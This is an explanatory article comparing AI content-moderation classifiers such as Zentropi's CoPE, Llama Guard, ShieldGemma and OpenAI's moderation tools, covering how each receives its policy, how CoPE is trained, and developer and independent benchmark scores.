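# Zentropi's CoPE compared with Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and gpt-oss-safeguard

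## The five classifiers and where each gets its rules

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is a family of small language models that the San Francisco startup Zentropi builds for content moderation. A user gives a CoPE model a content policy and a piece of content, both as text, and the model returns a label indicating whether the content falls under the policy. A model that reads content and returns this kind of label is a safety classifier. The other four classifiers compared here are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint and gpt-oss-safeguard model. The five differ in size, price and licence, but for anyone with their own rules to enforce, the most important difference is whether the rules come from the developer during training or from the user each time the classifier runs.

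### What a safety classifier does

Trust and safety teams, the people who write and enforce the rules of online services, used automated tools long before language models. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Zentropi's models, describes the progression from keyword filters and digital fingerprints of known files to classifiers that learn from human-labelled posts. On a large platform, the classifier is usually an early step in a longer process. The platform may automatically remove a post with a very high score, and it sends doubtful posts to a human reviewer.

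A company that runs a chatbot can also use the same tool to check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers it, and to check the reply before the user sees it. Unlike a forum post, which is a statement to other people, a prompt is a request, and whether a reply is harmful can depend on what the user asked for.

Suppose someone posts, "A man on the bus called my neighbour a ___ today. Nobody should have to hear that word," with a racial slur spelled out where the blank is. A children's homework forum might have a strict hate-speech policy, under which any post containing a listed slur violates, whatever the writer's purpose. A forum where people report and discuss racism might have a permissive one, under which aiming a slur at a person or group violates but quoting a slur to condemn it does not. The right label is "violating" on the first forum and "not violating" on the second, so a classifier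 that gives the post the same label on both must be wrong on one. Steerability is how far a classifier's labels change as they should when the policy changes and the content stays the same.

Comparisons of classifiers mostly come down to a few numbers. Take 1,000 posts, of which 50 violate the policy in force. A classifier flags 60 posts, and 40 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of violating items that it caught, is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

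F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. That would give a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, and an F1 of about 0.10.

All of these numbers depend on the policy. Suppose 10 of the 40 correct flags were on posts like the one about the bus, and the platform switches from the strict policy to the permissive one. If the classifier's labels stay the same, only 30 of its 60 flags are correct, and only 40 posts violate the policy. Precision falls to 0.50, recall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.60. A classifier can therefore score poorly on somebody else's policy because the rules differ, even if it is good at the job its developer built it for.

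The table lists the main versions in use in 2026. Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss are general language models with open weights, which anyone can download and run under a licence. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model with closed weights.

| Classifier | Base model | Input | Output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation (2024) | GPT-4o | Text, images | Flag and 0–1 score for each of 13 categories | Free web service |
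| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Llama 4 Scout | Text, images, category list | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Open weights, Llama 4 Community License |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Gemma 2 | Text, one guideline | "Yes" or "No", with a probability | Open weights, Gemma Terms of Use |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | gpt-oss | Text, user's policy | Written reasoning, then a label | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
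| CoPE-B-A4B (2026) | Gemma 4 | Text, user's policy | 1 or 0 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is the loosest of these licences and lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and Google's terms list prohibited uses.

### Rules learned from labelled examples

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a web service that scores content sent by a developer's software. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They defined the categories, collected labelled examples, trained a classifier on them, then searched real traffic for more examples worth labelling. OpenAI still builds the current model through a similar loop, which combines de-identified real-world data, expert labels and some synthetic text,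 according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

The synthetic text shows how a rule gets into such a model. OpenAI had found that its classifiers could be biased around mentions of particular groups, so it generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", putting in a group of people to make a hateful example or an object, such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. The model gets many examples of both kinds, and training adjusts it until its scores separate them. It is never told that insulting generalisations about ethnic groups are hateful. OpenAI writes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". To change the rule, someone has to relabel examples and retrain the model, and only OpenAI can do that for the endpoint.

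The present model, omni-moderation, dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced it as a GPT-4o derivative that reads images as well as text and does better than its predecessor in languages other than English. Its 13 categories fall into six families:

- harassment, and harassment with threats
- hate, and hate with threats
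- illicit advice, and illicit advice that involves violence or weapons
- self-harm, with separate categories for intent and for instructions
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence, and graphic violence

The developer gets a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, plus one overall flag. A developer can also request the scores and a chatbot's reply in a single call. Only six of the 13 categories work on images, and hate is not among them, so a screenshot of the bus post sent without text would get a hate score of 0 regardless of what it said.

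OpenAI's moderation endpoint should not flag the post if it is submitted as text. OpenAI defines the hate category as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race or religion, and a writer who condemns a slur does none of these. The forum on racism thus gets roughly the rule it wants, but it can't count on the right label. OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal or other safety-minded reply can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content, and the same could plausibly happen to a post.

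The children's forum is worse off. It can lower the score at which it removes a post, but the score measures the model's confidence that a post is hateful by OpenAI's definition. A threshold low enough to catch the bus post would also catch other posts with middling scores, many with no slur in them. A keyword list would serve the forum better. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and tells developers that custom policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

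### Category lists and guidelines in the prompt

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are also fixed-taxonomy classifiers, in that each developer trained its model around a list of harms it chose. But unlike OpenAI's moderation endpoint, both accept some of their rules as written input.

*Llama Guard* (Inan and colleagues at Meta, December 2023) introduced the first version, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on about 14,000 labelled prompts and replies. The input has four parts: an instruction to check either the user's message or the AI system's, a numbered list of categories with short descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The first list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns, drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning.

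Because the list is in the prompt, users can edit it, as Inan and colleagues intended. To prepare the model for such edits, they altered the lists in its training examples. In some examples they removed categories that the conversation did not violate. In others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not simply memorise which code went with which harm. This training rewards the model for checking whether hate is on the list.

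That is a narrower skill than the two forums need, because both list hate as a category but define it differently. Removing a category teaches the model that the category's presence matters, but gives it little practice with two definitions of hate that would give the same post opposite labels. Someone could write the strict rule into Llama Guard's hate category, and the model might follow it, but this part of the training doesn't specifically teach it to.

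Later versions kept the format and lengthened the list. Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories and Llama Guard 3 had 14, most of them from a hazard list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Both came out in 2024. Meta made Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) by cutting down the larger Llama 4 Scout to 12 billion parameters, and it reads images as well as text. Its categories include hate, sexual content and self-harm, which any forum moderator would expect. They also include defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal), intellectual property, elections and abuse of code interpreters, which matter to a company answerable for what its chatbot writes. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who sell a rival product, argue that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma may therefore be a poor fit for moderating user posts in general, and the category list supports their argument.

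ShieldGemma checks text against one rule at a time. Zeng and colleagues at Google presented it in *ShieldGemma* (2024), in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt contains the text to check, a written guideline, and a question asking whether the text breaks that guideline. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability it gives to "Yes" serves as a score. Google supplies guidelines for four harms: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. To check for all four, a platform runs the model four times. ShieldGemma 2 (2025), built on Gemma 3, checks images for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. Like OpenAI's endpoint, it has no hate category for images.

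In principle, the children's forum could therefore replace Google's hate guideline with its own. Chakrabarti and colleagues nonetheless class ShieldGemma among the models with pre-defined policies, while they describe Llama Guard 4 as promptable with few or no examples. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, since both models' prompts have a place for written rules. How well a model follows new rules depends on whether it had to use the wording of the rules during training. If every hate speech example in training comes with the same standard guideline, the model can label them all correctly without using the guideline's details. It will then do well on the developer's definition but may apply that definition even when a user's rules differ. Policies can therefore be fixed to different degrees, and the prompt format alone doesn't show how fixed a given model's policy is.

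### The user's policy as an input

gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules from a policy that the developer supplies with the content, so it has no built-in list to edit. It writes out its reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI released it on 29 October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes. By OpenAI's figures, the larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and fits on a single high-end data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that the models take only text and that the developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

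The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a reasoning model policies and content to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgement of human experts. The company uses the tool to change its own rules faster than it could by retraining a classifier. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum, for example, could use the public version to find posts about cheating.

For the bus post, the children's forum would paste in the strict policy and the forum on racism the permissive one. The reasoning is useful when the label is wrong. If the model's reasoning treats the post as harmless because its author disapproves of the slur, the children's forum can see that its policy needs a sentence ruling out that excuse. With only a score of 0.4 from the moderation endpoint, the forum couldn't see what went wrong. Generating the reasoning takes extra time and computing power,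 and OpenAI recommends the model for cases where the quality of the label matters more than speed.

OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which works to make safety tools open, shared and auditable. ROOST helped find out what developers needed, tested the model and produced documentation. It also runs the ROOST Model Community, where safety practitioners and model developers share their experience with open models. CoPE-B-A4B joined the community in May 2026. For teams without their own policy, ROOST hosts "policy packs", ready-made policies contributed by others, including a set from OpenAI on teenage safety.

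Zentropi approached the same problem from the side of the people who write policies. Its founders, as the Civic Tech Field Guide's *CoPE* entry lists them, are Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner. Chakrabarti led the civic integrity team at Facebook. Willner, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was head of content policy at the same company, then of community policy at Airbnb and of trust and safety at OpenAI. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) marks the company's second birthday in the first week of November 2026, which puts its founding in November 2024. It is a public benefit company, a business that commits itself to a social purpose besides profit. It has released three main text models:

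- CoPE-A-9B, with 9 billion parameters on Gemma 2, which ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* dates to 20 July 2025, though Zentropi had published a description and offered the weights to pilot partners by December 2024.
- CoPE-B-A4B, from May 2026, on Gemma 4, with about 25 billion parameters of which 3.8 billion are active at a time.
- CoPE-B-S1, from 22 October 2026, also with open weights, which applies many policies to one piece of content in a single run.

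The first of these was released under an OpenRAIL licence and the second under Apache 2.0. Only subscribers can use a version of CoPE-B that also processes images and video, according to Zentropi's *Content Classifiers That Follows Your Policy*.

Zentropi's *CoPE-A* sets out the form a policy should take. The policy opens with an overview, defines its terms, explains how to treat ambiguous language, and then describes each label under two headings, "Includes" and "Excludes". The two forums' policies differ in what they put under these headings. In the strict policy, "Includes" covers any appearance of a listed slur, whatever the purpose, and there are no exceptions. In the permissive policy, "Includes" covers slurs aimed at someone, and "Excludes" covers quoting a slur to report or condemn it. If CoPE applies each policy as written, it gives the bus post a 1 under the strict policy and a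 0 under the permissive one.

CoPE is a single-pass model that outputs only a digit, without reasoning first. The digit's probability can serve as a confidence score, and Coop, a moderation tool from ROOST, uses it that way, treating 0.5 as "uncertain". But a policy writer who gets the wrong digit has to guess which sentence of the policy caused it.

In *Would it stay up?*, Karg runs a public online experiment much like the slur case. Visitors pick a statement, and CoPE labels it under 29 successive versions of nine platforms' rules, going back to 2022. The statement stays the same, so a change of verdict points to a change in the rule. Karg presents the results as a model's reading of written rules, which may differ from what the platforms remove. He also asks the model about each possible outcome, such as removal or reduced reach, separately, because asking about two at once changed its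 answers.

Applying several policies at once is a known weakness of language models, and a problem for a platform with a long rulebook. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* warns that policies which try to apply several labels at once will not work with that model. Zentropi tries to fix this with CoPE-B-S1, which takes up to 26 policy questions together and returns a separate probability for each. Its *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) says the model was trained specifically to keep the answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before a sensitive step.

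A classifier that takes the user's policy as input is still limited by its training. Zentropi tuned CoPE-B-A4B for policies in US English and expects it to do worse in other languages. The model also cannot check facts outside the text, so a policy against false claims works only if it specifies which claims are false.

### What was still available in December 2026

All five were still in use in 2026, and no developer appears to have withdrawn one. In late November, OpenAI's developer guide still listed omni-moderation as the model behind the endpoint, and its sample code paired it with the company's newest chatbot model. OpenAI was still distributing gpt-oss-safeguard in August. Zentropi's comparison of November 2026 lists a hosted price for Llama Guard 4, and Zentropi tested the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma that May. Withdrawing an open-weight model would have less effect than withdrawing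 a web service, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

OpenAI has added two related products. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces a tool that detects abuse images and is available only to approved organisations. It fills a gap in the moderation endpoint, whose category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. The second product, the Decisions API, gives quick answers to questions with a limited set of options. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) made it generally available on the day CoPE-B-S1 came out. OpenAI describes it as a general tool for choices such as where to route a request, and a developer could presumably use it for moderation questions.

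Omni-moderation and the text version of ShieldGemma date from 2024, and Llama Guard 4 from spring 2025. CoPE-B-A4B uses a base model two Gemma generations newer than ShieldGemma's. When a 2026 CoPE model outscores these older classifiers, part of the gap may therefore come from its newer base model rather than from being given the policy.

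## How CoPE is trained, and what the developers' own tests show

A classifier learns to use the wording of a policy only if the wording matters during training. Zentropi therefore built CoPE's training data so that the same post appears several times, each time with a different policy, and the correct label depends on the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this method contradictory example training.

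### Contradictory example training

Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and a label. The post about the slur on the bus would appear once with the strict policy and the label 1, and once with the permissive policy and the label 0. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of them wrong. If the post appears under five policies and violates three of them, a model has to use the policy text to be right more than three times out of five.

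The team worked in seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which they defined narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation. For each area they first wrote a "seed" policy of moderate strictness, because such policies tend to have many inclusions and many exceptions. They then wrote four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by widening or narrowing the inclusions and exceptions, and worded each one differently.

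In some harm areas, the developers also made three to five versions of each of the five policies. They made each version by deleting a subcategory or definition, such as one group from a list of protected groups, and leaving the rest word for word. A single area could have 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same posts.

With the strictness variations alone, a model could guess how permissive a policy is from the length of its "Excludes" list, then flag every post above some level of nastiness. The small deletions block this shortcut by creating policies that look equally strict but differ by one protected group. Llama Guard's training similarly removed whole categories from the prompt, but CoPE's training also changes the definition inside a category. CoPE's team made the small deletions only in some areas, so the shortcut may still work in others.

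A policy doesn't have to be wise to be useful for training. A hate-speech policy with an odd list of protected groups is useful because the model can't guess the list from general knowledge. The team used the finished examples to tune Gemma 2 9B for CoPE-A with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Binocular labelling

The method fails if the policies are vague. Under a rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model can get most labels right by relying on a general sense of what people find offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore required policies clear enough that independent readers would apply them alike, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between their labels. They also ruled out policies that depend on outside facts or on guesses about an author's intentions. For example, the permissive forum's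 policy could exempt posts that explicitly condemn a slur, but it could not exempt posts because their authors meant well.

To check every draft policy by hand, several people would have to label the whole dataset again after each revision. The team replaced most of that work with a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
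2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels a set of posts under the rewritten policy and then labels the same posts under the original.
3. People set aside all the posts that got the same label twice. They read only the mismatches, and for each one they keep the label that follows the policy more faithfully.
4. They revise the policy wherever the mismatches, or SafetyKit's written explanations, point to an unclear phrase or a missing case.
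5. They repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. One set serves as the answer key for the other.

A draft might forbid "posts containing an attack with a slur", while the rewrite forbids "posts that attack someone with a slur". The bus post contains an attack by the man on the bus, but its writer attacks nobody, so SafetyKit might label it 1 under the first wording and 0 under the second. A person would then see the mismatch and add a sentence about reported speech.

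The procedure saves a great deal of reading, but the team's stated requirement is that people agree with each other, and the stopping rule only checks whether one GPT-4 tool gives the same label under two wordings. If the tool misreads both wordings in the same way, the labels match and no person looks at the post. The team corrected labels by hand at the end, but that check also started from disagreements, so some of these errors probably went into the training data as correct answers.

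The need for clear policies also limits who can use the method well. Different readers will apply a rule like "be respectful" differently, so a forum that relies mainly on that rule doesn't have a clear enough policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may not meet this requirement, and suggest that having to spell out the criteria may be useful in itself.

Zentropi now sells help with this step. Its *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes a tool that takes a policy and a set of posts the customer has already labelled, writes many revisions of the policy, tests each one with CoPE, and keeps the one that leads CoPE to match the customer's labels most closely. The tool is quick because CoPE needs no retraining when the policy changes. A human moderator might not find the chosen revision any clearer than the original policy.

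### CoPE-A's scores, December 2025

The team tested CoPE-A on posts and policy variations that they had kept out of training. They compared it with general models, which received the same policies, and with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which they scored only on harms within those models' own categories. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Test set | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma-9B |
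|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity, internal | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content, internal | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm, internal | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment, internal | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

On the internal hate-speech set, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 88% and a recall of 64%, so it missed over a third of the violating posts. ShieldGemma caught 98% of them, but about a third of its flags were wrong. These results would be expected if Llama Guard's fixed taxonomy defines hate speech more narrowly than Zentropi's policies and ShieldGemma's defines it more broadly, although different flagging thresholds could also produce them.

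CoPE-A's lead nearly disappears on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset that Zentropi did not create. One plausible reason is that the built-in definitions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma happen to fit Ethos well, so reading a policy brings little benefit. Another is that CoPE-A learned patterns specific to the pipeline that labelled both its training data and the internal test. Both explanations are probably true, since Llama Guard rises from 74% on the internal test to 83% on Ethos, which fits the first, and CoPE-A falls from 91% to 84%, which fits the second.

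Harassment was CoPE-A's weakest area, though it still beat the other models there. GPT-4o flagged so few posts that it caught only 17% of the violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the problem comes from inconsistent data or from harassment itself, which often depends on who is speaking to whom. They also ran tests on violent threats and drug sales, but the paper has no table for either.

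The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of the contradictory examples. That would require training a second model on the same number of posts but with only one policy per harm area. If that model scored as well as CoPE-A on unfamiliar policies, ordinary fine-tuning would explain the result. The paper doesn't report untuned Gemma 2's score either, so it's unclear how much the training improved performance overall.

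### CoPE-B's scores, May 2026

The model card for CoPE-B-A4B, the description that Zentropi published with the weights, does include the untuned base model. It also covers all seven harm areas and includes the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. These are the F1 scores for the models most relevant here:

| Model | Average | Drugs | Harassment | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual | Toxicity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
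| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-A-9B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4, untuned | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
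| Llama Guard 4 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 2026 average puts CoPE-B 0.23 ahead of ShieldGemma, but a like-for-like comparison would show a smaller gap. The average includes harms ShieldGemma was not built to detect, such as violence, where it caught about 5% of the violating posts. In 2025 Chakrabarti and colleagues left fixed-taxonomy classifiers out of the tables for such harms because including them "seemed unfair". On the four areas where they did score ShieldGemma that year (hate, sexual content, self-harm and harassment), CoPE-B averages about 0.83 and ShieldGemma 0.69, which narrows the gap to 0.14. The larger gap would still matter to a platform that needs a violence rule, since ShieldGemma would fail it there.

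CoPE-B's lead over the other models that were given the policy comes almost entirely from toxicity and violence. Averaged over the other five areas, CoPE-B scores 0.82, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and untuned Gemma 4 both score 0.81, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.84. On drugs and sexual content, Zentropi's tuning made the model worse than the Gemma 4 it started from. A recent general model can evidently apply many written policies fairly well without special training.

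The toxicity result is still the best evidence in the card for Zentropi's method. The toxicity policy is unusually narrow. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of its flags were wrong, presumably because it also flagged rude posts that the policy allows. CoPE-B caught 85% of the violations and was wrong in 24% of its flags, as expected of a model that follows the policy's wording closely. But CoPE-B had seen many versions of Zentropi's toxicity policy in training, and the test policies were new texts on familiar subjects. The result therefore can't show whether CoPE-B was following the wording or relying on familiarity with Zentropi's idea of toxicity. A policy on an unfamiliar subject, such as cheating in a game, would be a better test.

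The test also seems to be small. The card gives no sample sizes, but the recall figures for toxicity move in steps of about 0.03 (1.0, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91), as they would with 33 violating posts. By the same reasoning, there were about 30 violating posts for drugs and 39 for violence. With 33 posts, chance alone could shift a recall of 0.85 by about 0.12 in either direction. The top three scores in the table (0.81, 0.80 and 0.78) are too close to rank those models.

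CoPE-A's scores fell after Zentropi relabelled the test set, although the model was the same. It scored 91% on hate speech in the 2025 paper and 0.81 in the 2026 card, and its toxicity score fell from 90% to 0.77. The training and test posts behind the 2026 card are separate parts of one internal dataset. Such a test can show that the model learned what the developer intended and can apply it to new posts, but not whether another moderation team would accept the labels as correct. It also favours a model trained on the same labellers' decisions.

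CoPE-B also does worse than its predecessor on sexual content, where F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.81. It catches slightly more violations, but its precision dropped from 0.98 to 0.69, so almost a third of its flags are wrong. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the card for the version that also accepts images, lists 0.92 on the same test, so the new base model alone doesn't explain the fall. That version has the highest overall score, 0.82, but all its scores are for text. For the text-only model, Zentropi recommends adjusting the policy until it fits a set of posts the platform has labelled itself. It also advises customers who move from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to revise their policies and reset their confidence thresholds. Users of OpenAI's endpoint face similar upkeep when the model behind it changes.

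### Steerability and CoPE-B-S1

F1 on a fixed set of policies doesn't directly measure steerability, which is whether a model's labels change when the policy does. Zentropi has a separate benchmark for that. The scores below come from Zentropi's November 2026 comparison, except CoPE-B-A4B's, which Zentropi reported when it launched CoPE-B-S1 in October. The last column repeats the average F1 from the May card where there is one.

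| Model | Steerability | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | 0.52 |

Llama Guard 4 scores close to zero on steerability despite an F1 of 0.52. This suggests that the benchmark gives little or no credit for labels that would be the same under any policy, as a steerability score should. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b have the same average F1 but differ by 0.2 on steerability, so the two scores measure different things.

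CoPE-B-A4B has the best average F1 in the table, but its steerability is well below that of gpt-oss-120b, a general reasoning model with no special training in moderation, and barely above that of Jev, a general-purpose decision model. This is awkward for Zentropi because training on contradictory examples was supposed to make the model steerable. One possible explanation is that familiarity with Zentropi's subjects and labels helped more on the May test, while the steerability benchmark depends more on noticing what a policy changes. The comparison doesn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE's closest competitor, so it can't show which of the two follows a changed policy better.

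CoPE-B-S1 makes up most of the difference. Zentropi attributes the improvement to training on more safety domains. The model also works differently from earlier CoPE models. A language model normally reads its input in one pass and then writes its answer token by token, with a further pass for each token. With CoPE-B-S1, the software takes the answers to all the policy questions directly from the first pass, without generating any text. Adding a policy therefore lengthens the input but doesn't require another run.

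Zentropi trains CoPE to answer each question independently, to keep one answer from influencing the others. Otherwise, a post that is clearly harassment might also be flagged as hate speech only because the two questions appear together. Zentropi also wrote serving software that processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for each new post. This suits moderation, where the policies may be several pages long and the post only one sentence.

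### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard also gives the model several policies at once with each piece of content. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label for every policy. On this measure, which OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, scored 43.2%.

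These scores are lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies, because an item counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If a model labels each policy correctly with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *k* policies right with probability *q*^*k*. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies per item, and about 93% with ten. The scores therefore can't be compared with CoPE's F1. Even so, OpenAI's best policy-reading model makes at least one mistake on nearly half the items when it has to apply several policies together.

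OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* also gives F1 scores on the moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of real prompts to a chatbot, labeled by outside researchers.

| Model | ToxicChat (F1, %) | OpenAI moderation set, 2022 (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | 82.9 |
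| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 81.3 | 82.8 |

The table includes both untuned gpt-oss models, so it shows how much OpenAI's tuning helped. The tuning added between 2.5 and 4.2 points, about as much as Zentropi's tuning added to Gemma 4 on average. Model size made little difference, as the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model matched the larger one on OpenAI's dataset and slightly beat it on ToxicChat.

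The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beats gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points on two datasets that OpenAI labeled, its internal test and its 2022 dataset, but trails it by 1.7 points on ToxicChat, which others labeled.

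## Outside tests of whether classifiers follow the policy they are given

Outside testers don't score a model against its own developer's labels, but they have to supply a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard because it has no default one. When ServiceNow's researchers compared it with their own classifier in *AprielGuard* (2025), they gave it their own list of harms and their own prompt. Testers can run Llama Guard and ShieldGemma without writing a policy.

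gpt-oss-safeguard's score depends partly on the policy the tester supplies. A low score may mean that the model didn't follow that policy, or that it correctly followed a policy that differs from the rules used to label the test data. A test of CoPE would have the same problem. Five studies from 2026 give scores for at least one of CoPE's four competitors, but none tested CoPE. They show how well other models follow a supplied policy, but can't confirm or contradict Zentropi's own figures.

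### Benchmarks where only some models get the rules

Classifiers that read a policy show little visible advantage on ordinary safety benchmarks. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) averaged results over eight sets of mostly harmful or harmful-looking chatbot exchanges. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 0.78, Llama Guard 4 had 0.75, and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had 0.53. WildGuard, another fixed-taxonomy classifier, beat all three with 0.84, though one of the eight sets came from WildGuard's own developers. The ShieldGemma result needs some caution because the 9-billion-parameter version scored only 0.15, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.42, which suggests that the prompt or the flagging threshold suited ShieldGemma badly.

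In a second test, on replies to nine kinds of attack, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.90 and the largest ShieldGemma model scored 0.44. The people who labelled the replies used the MLCommons hazard list, and gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt followed the same list. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that this made a high score likely.

Their third test is more relevant to a forum with unusual rules. They replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and ran the models on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled 90% correctly and the untuned gpt-oss-20b 86%. A classifier given a written policy can evidently work outside the usual harm areas. But a difference of four edits is too small to show that OpenAI's tuning helped, and a model trained on Wikipedia could probably spot much of the vandalism without the policy.

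The inputs differ most in *BABELSAFE*, a multilingual test by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026). They extracted rules from 17 AI laws and official guidelines, then generated requests and replies in 13 language settings without translating them from English. The table gives F1 scores on their benchmark and, in the last column, the average on six older multilingual benchmarks.

| Classifier | Simple requests | Requests with local context | Chatbot replies | Older benchmarks |
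|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

On the new benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each item, but gave Llama Guard and the moderation endpoint only the item. The endpoint scored near zero, probably because its 13 categories don't cover many of the duties in AI laws. Those scores don't mean that it fails outside English, since it scores 0.57 on the older benchmarks. The main results include no run of gpt-oss-safeguard without the rule, so they can't show how much of its lead came from having the rule.

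gpt-oss-safeguard applied rules well in several languages when it was given exactly the right rule. It was weaker on chatbot replies, where it raised no false alarms but caught only 44% of violations. Five language models produced the labels, which are imperfect; human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time on a sample.

### Policies with many rules

A platform doesn't know which of its rules a post might break, so it has to give the model more than the one relevant rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle several rules at once. Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne built 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and wrote three policies for each. The model has to list every numbered rule that the chatbot broke.

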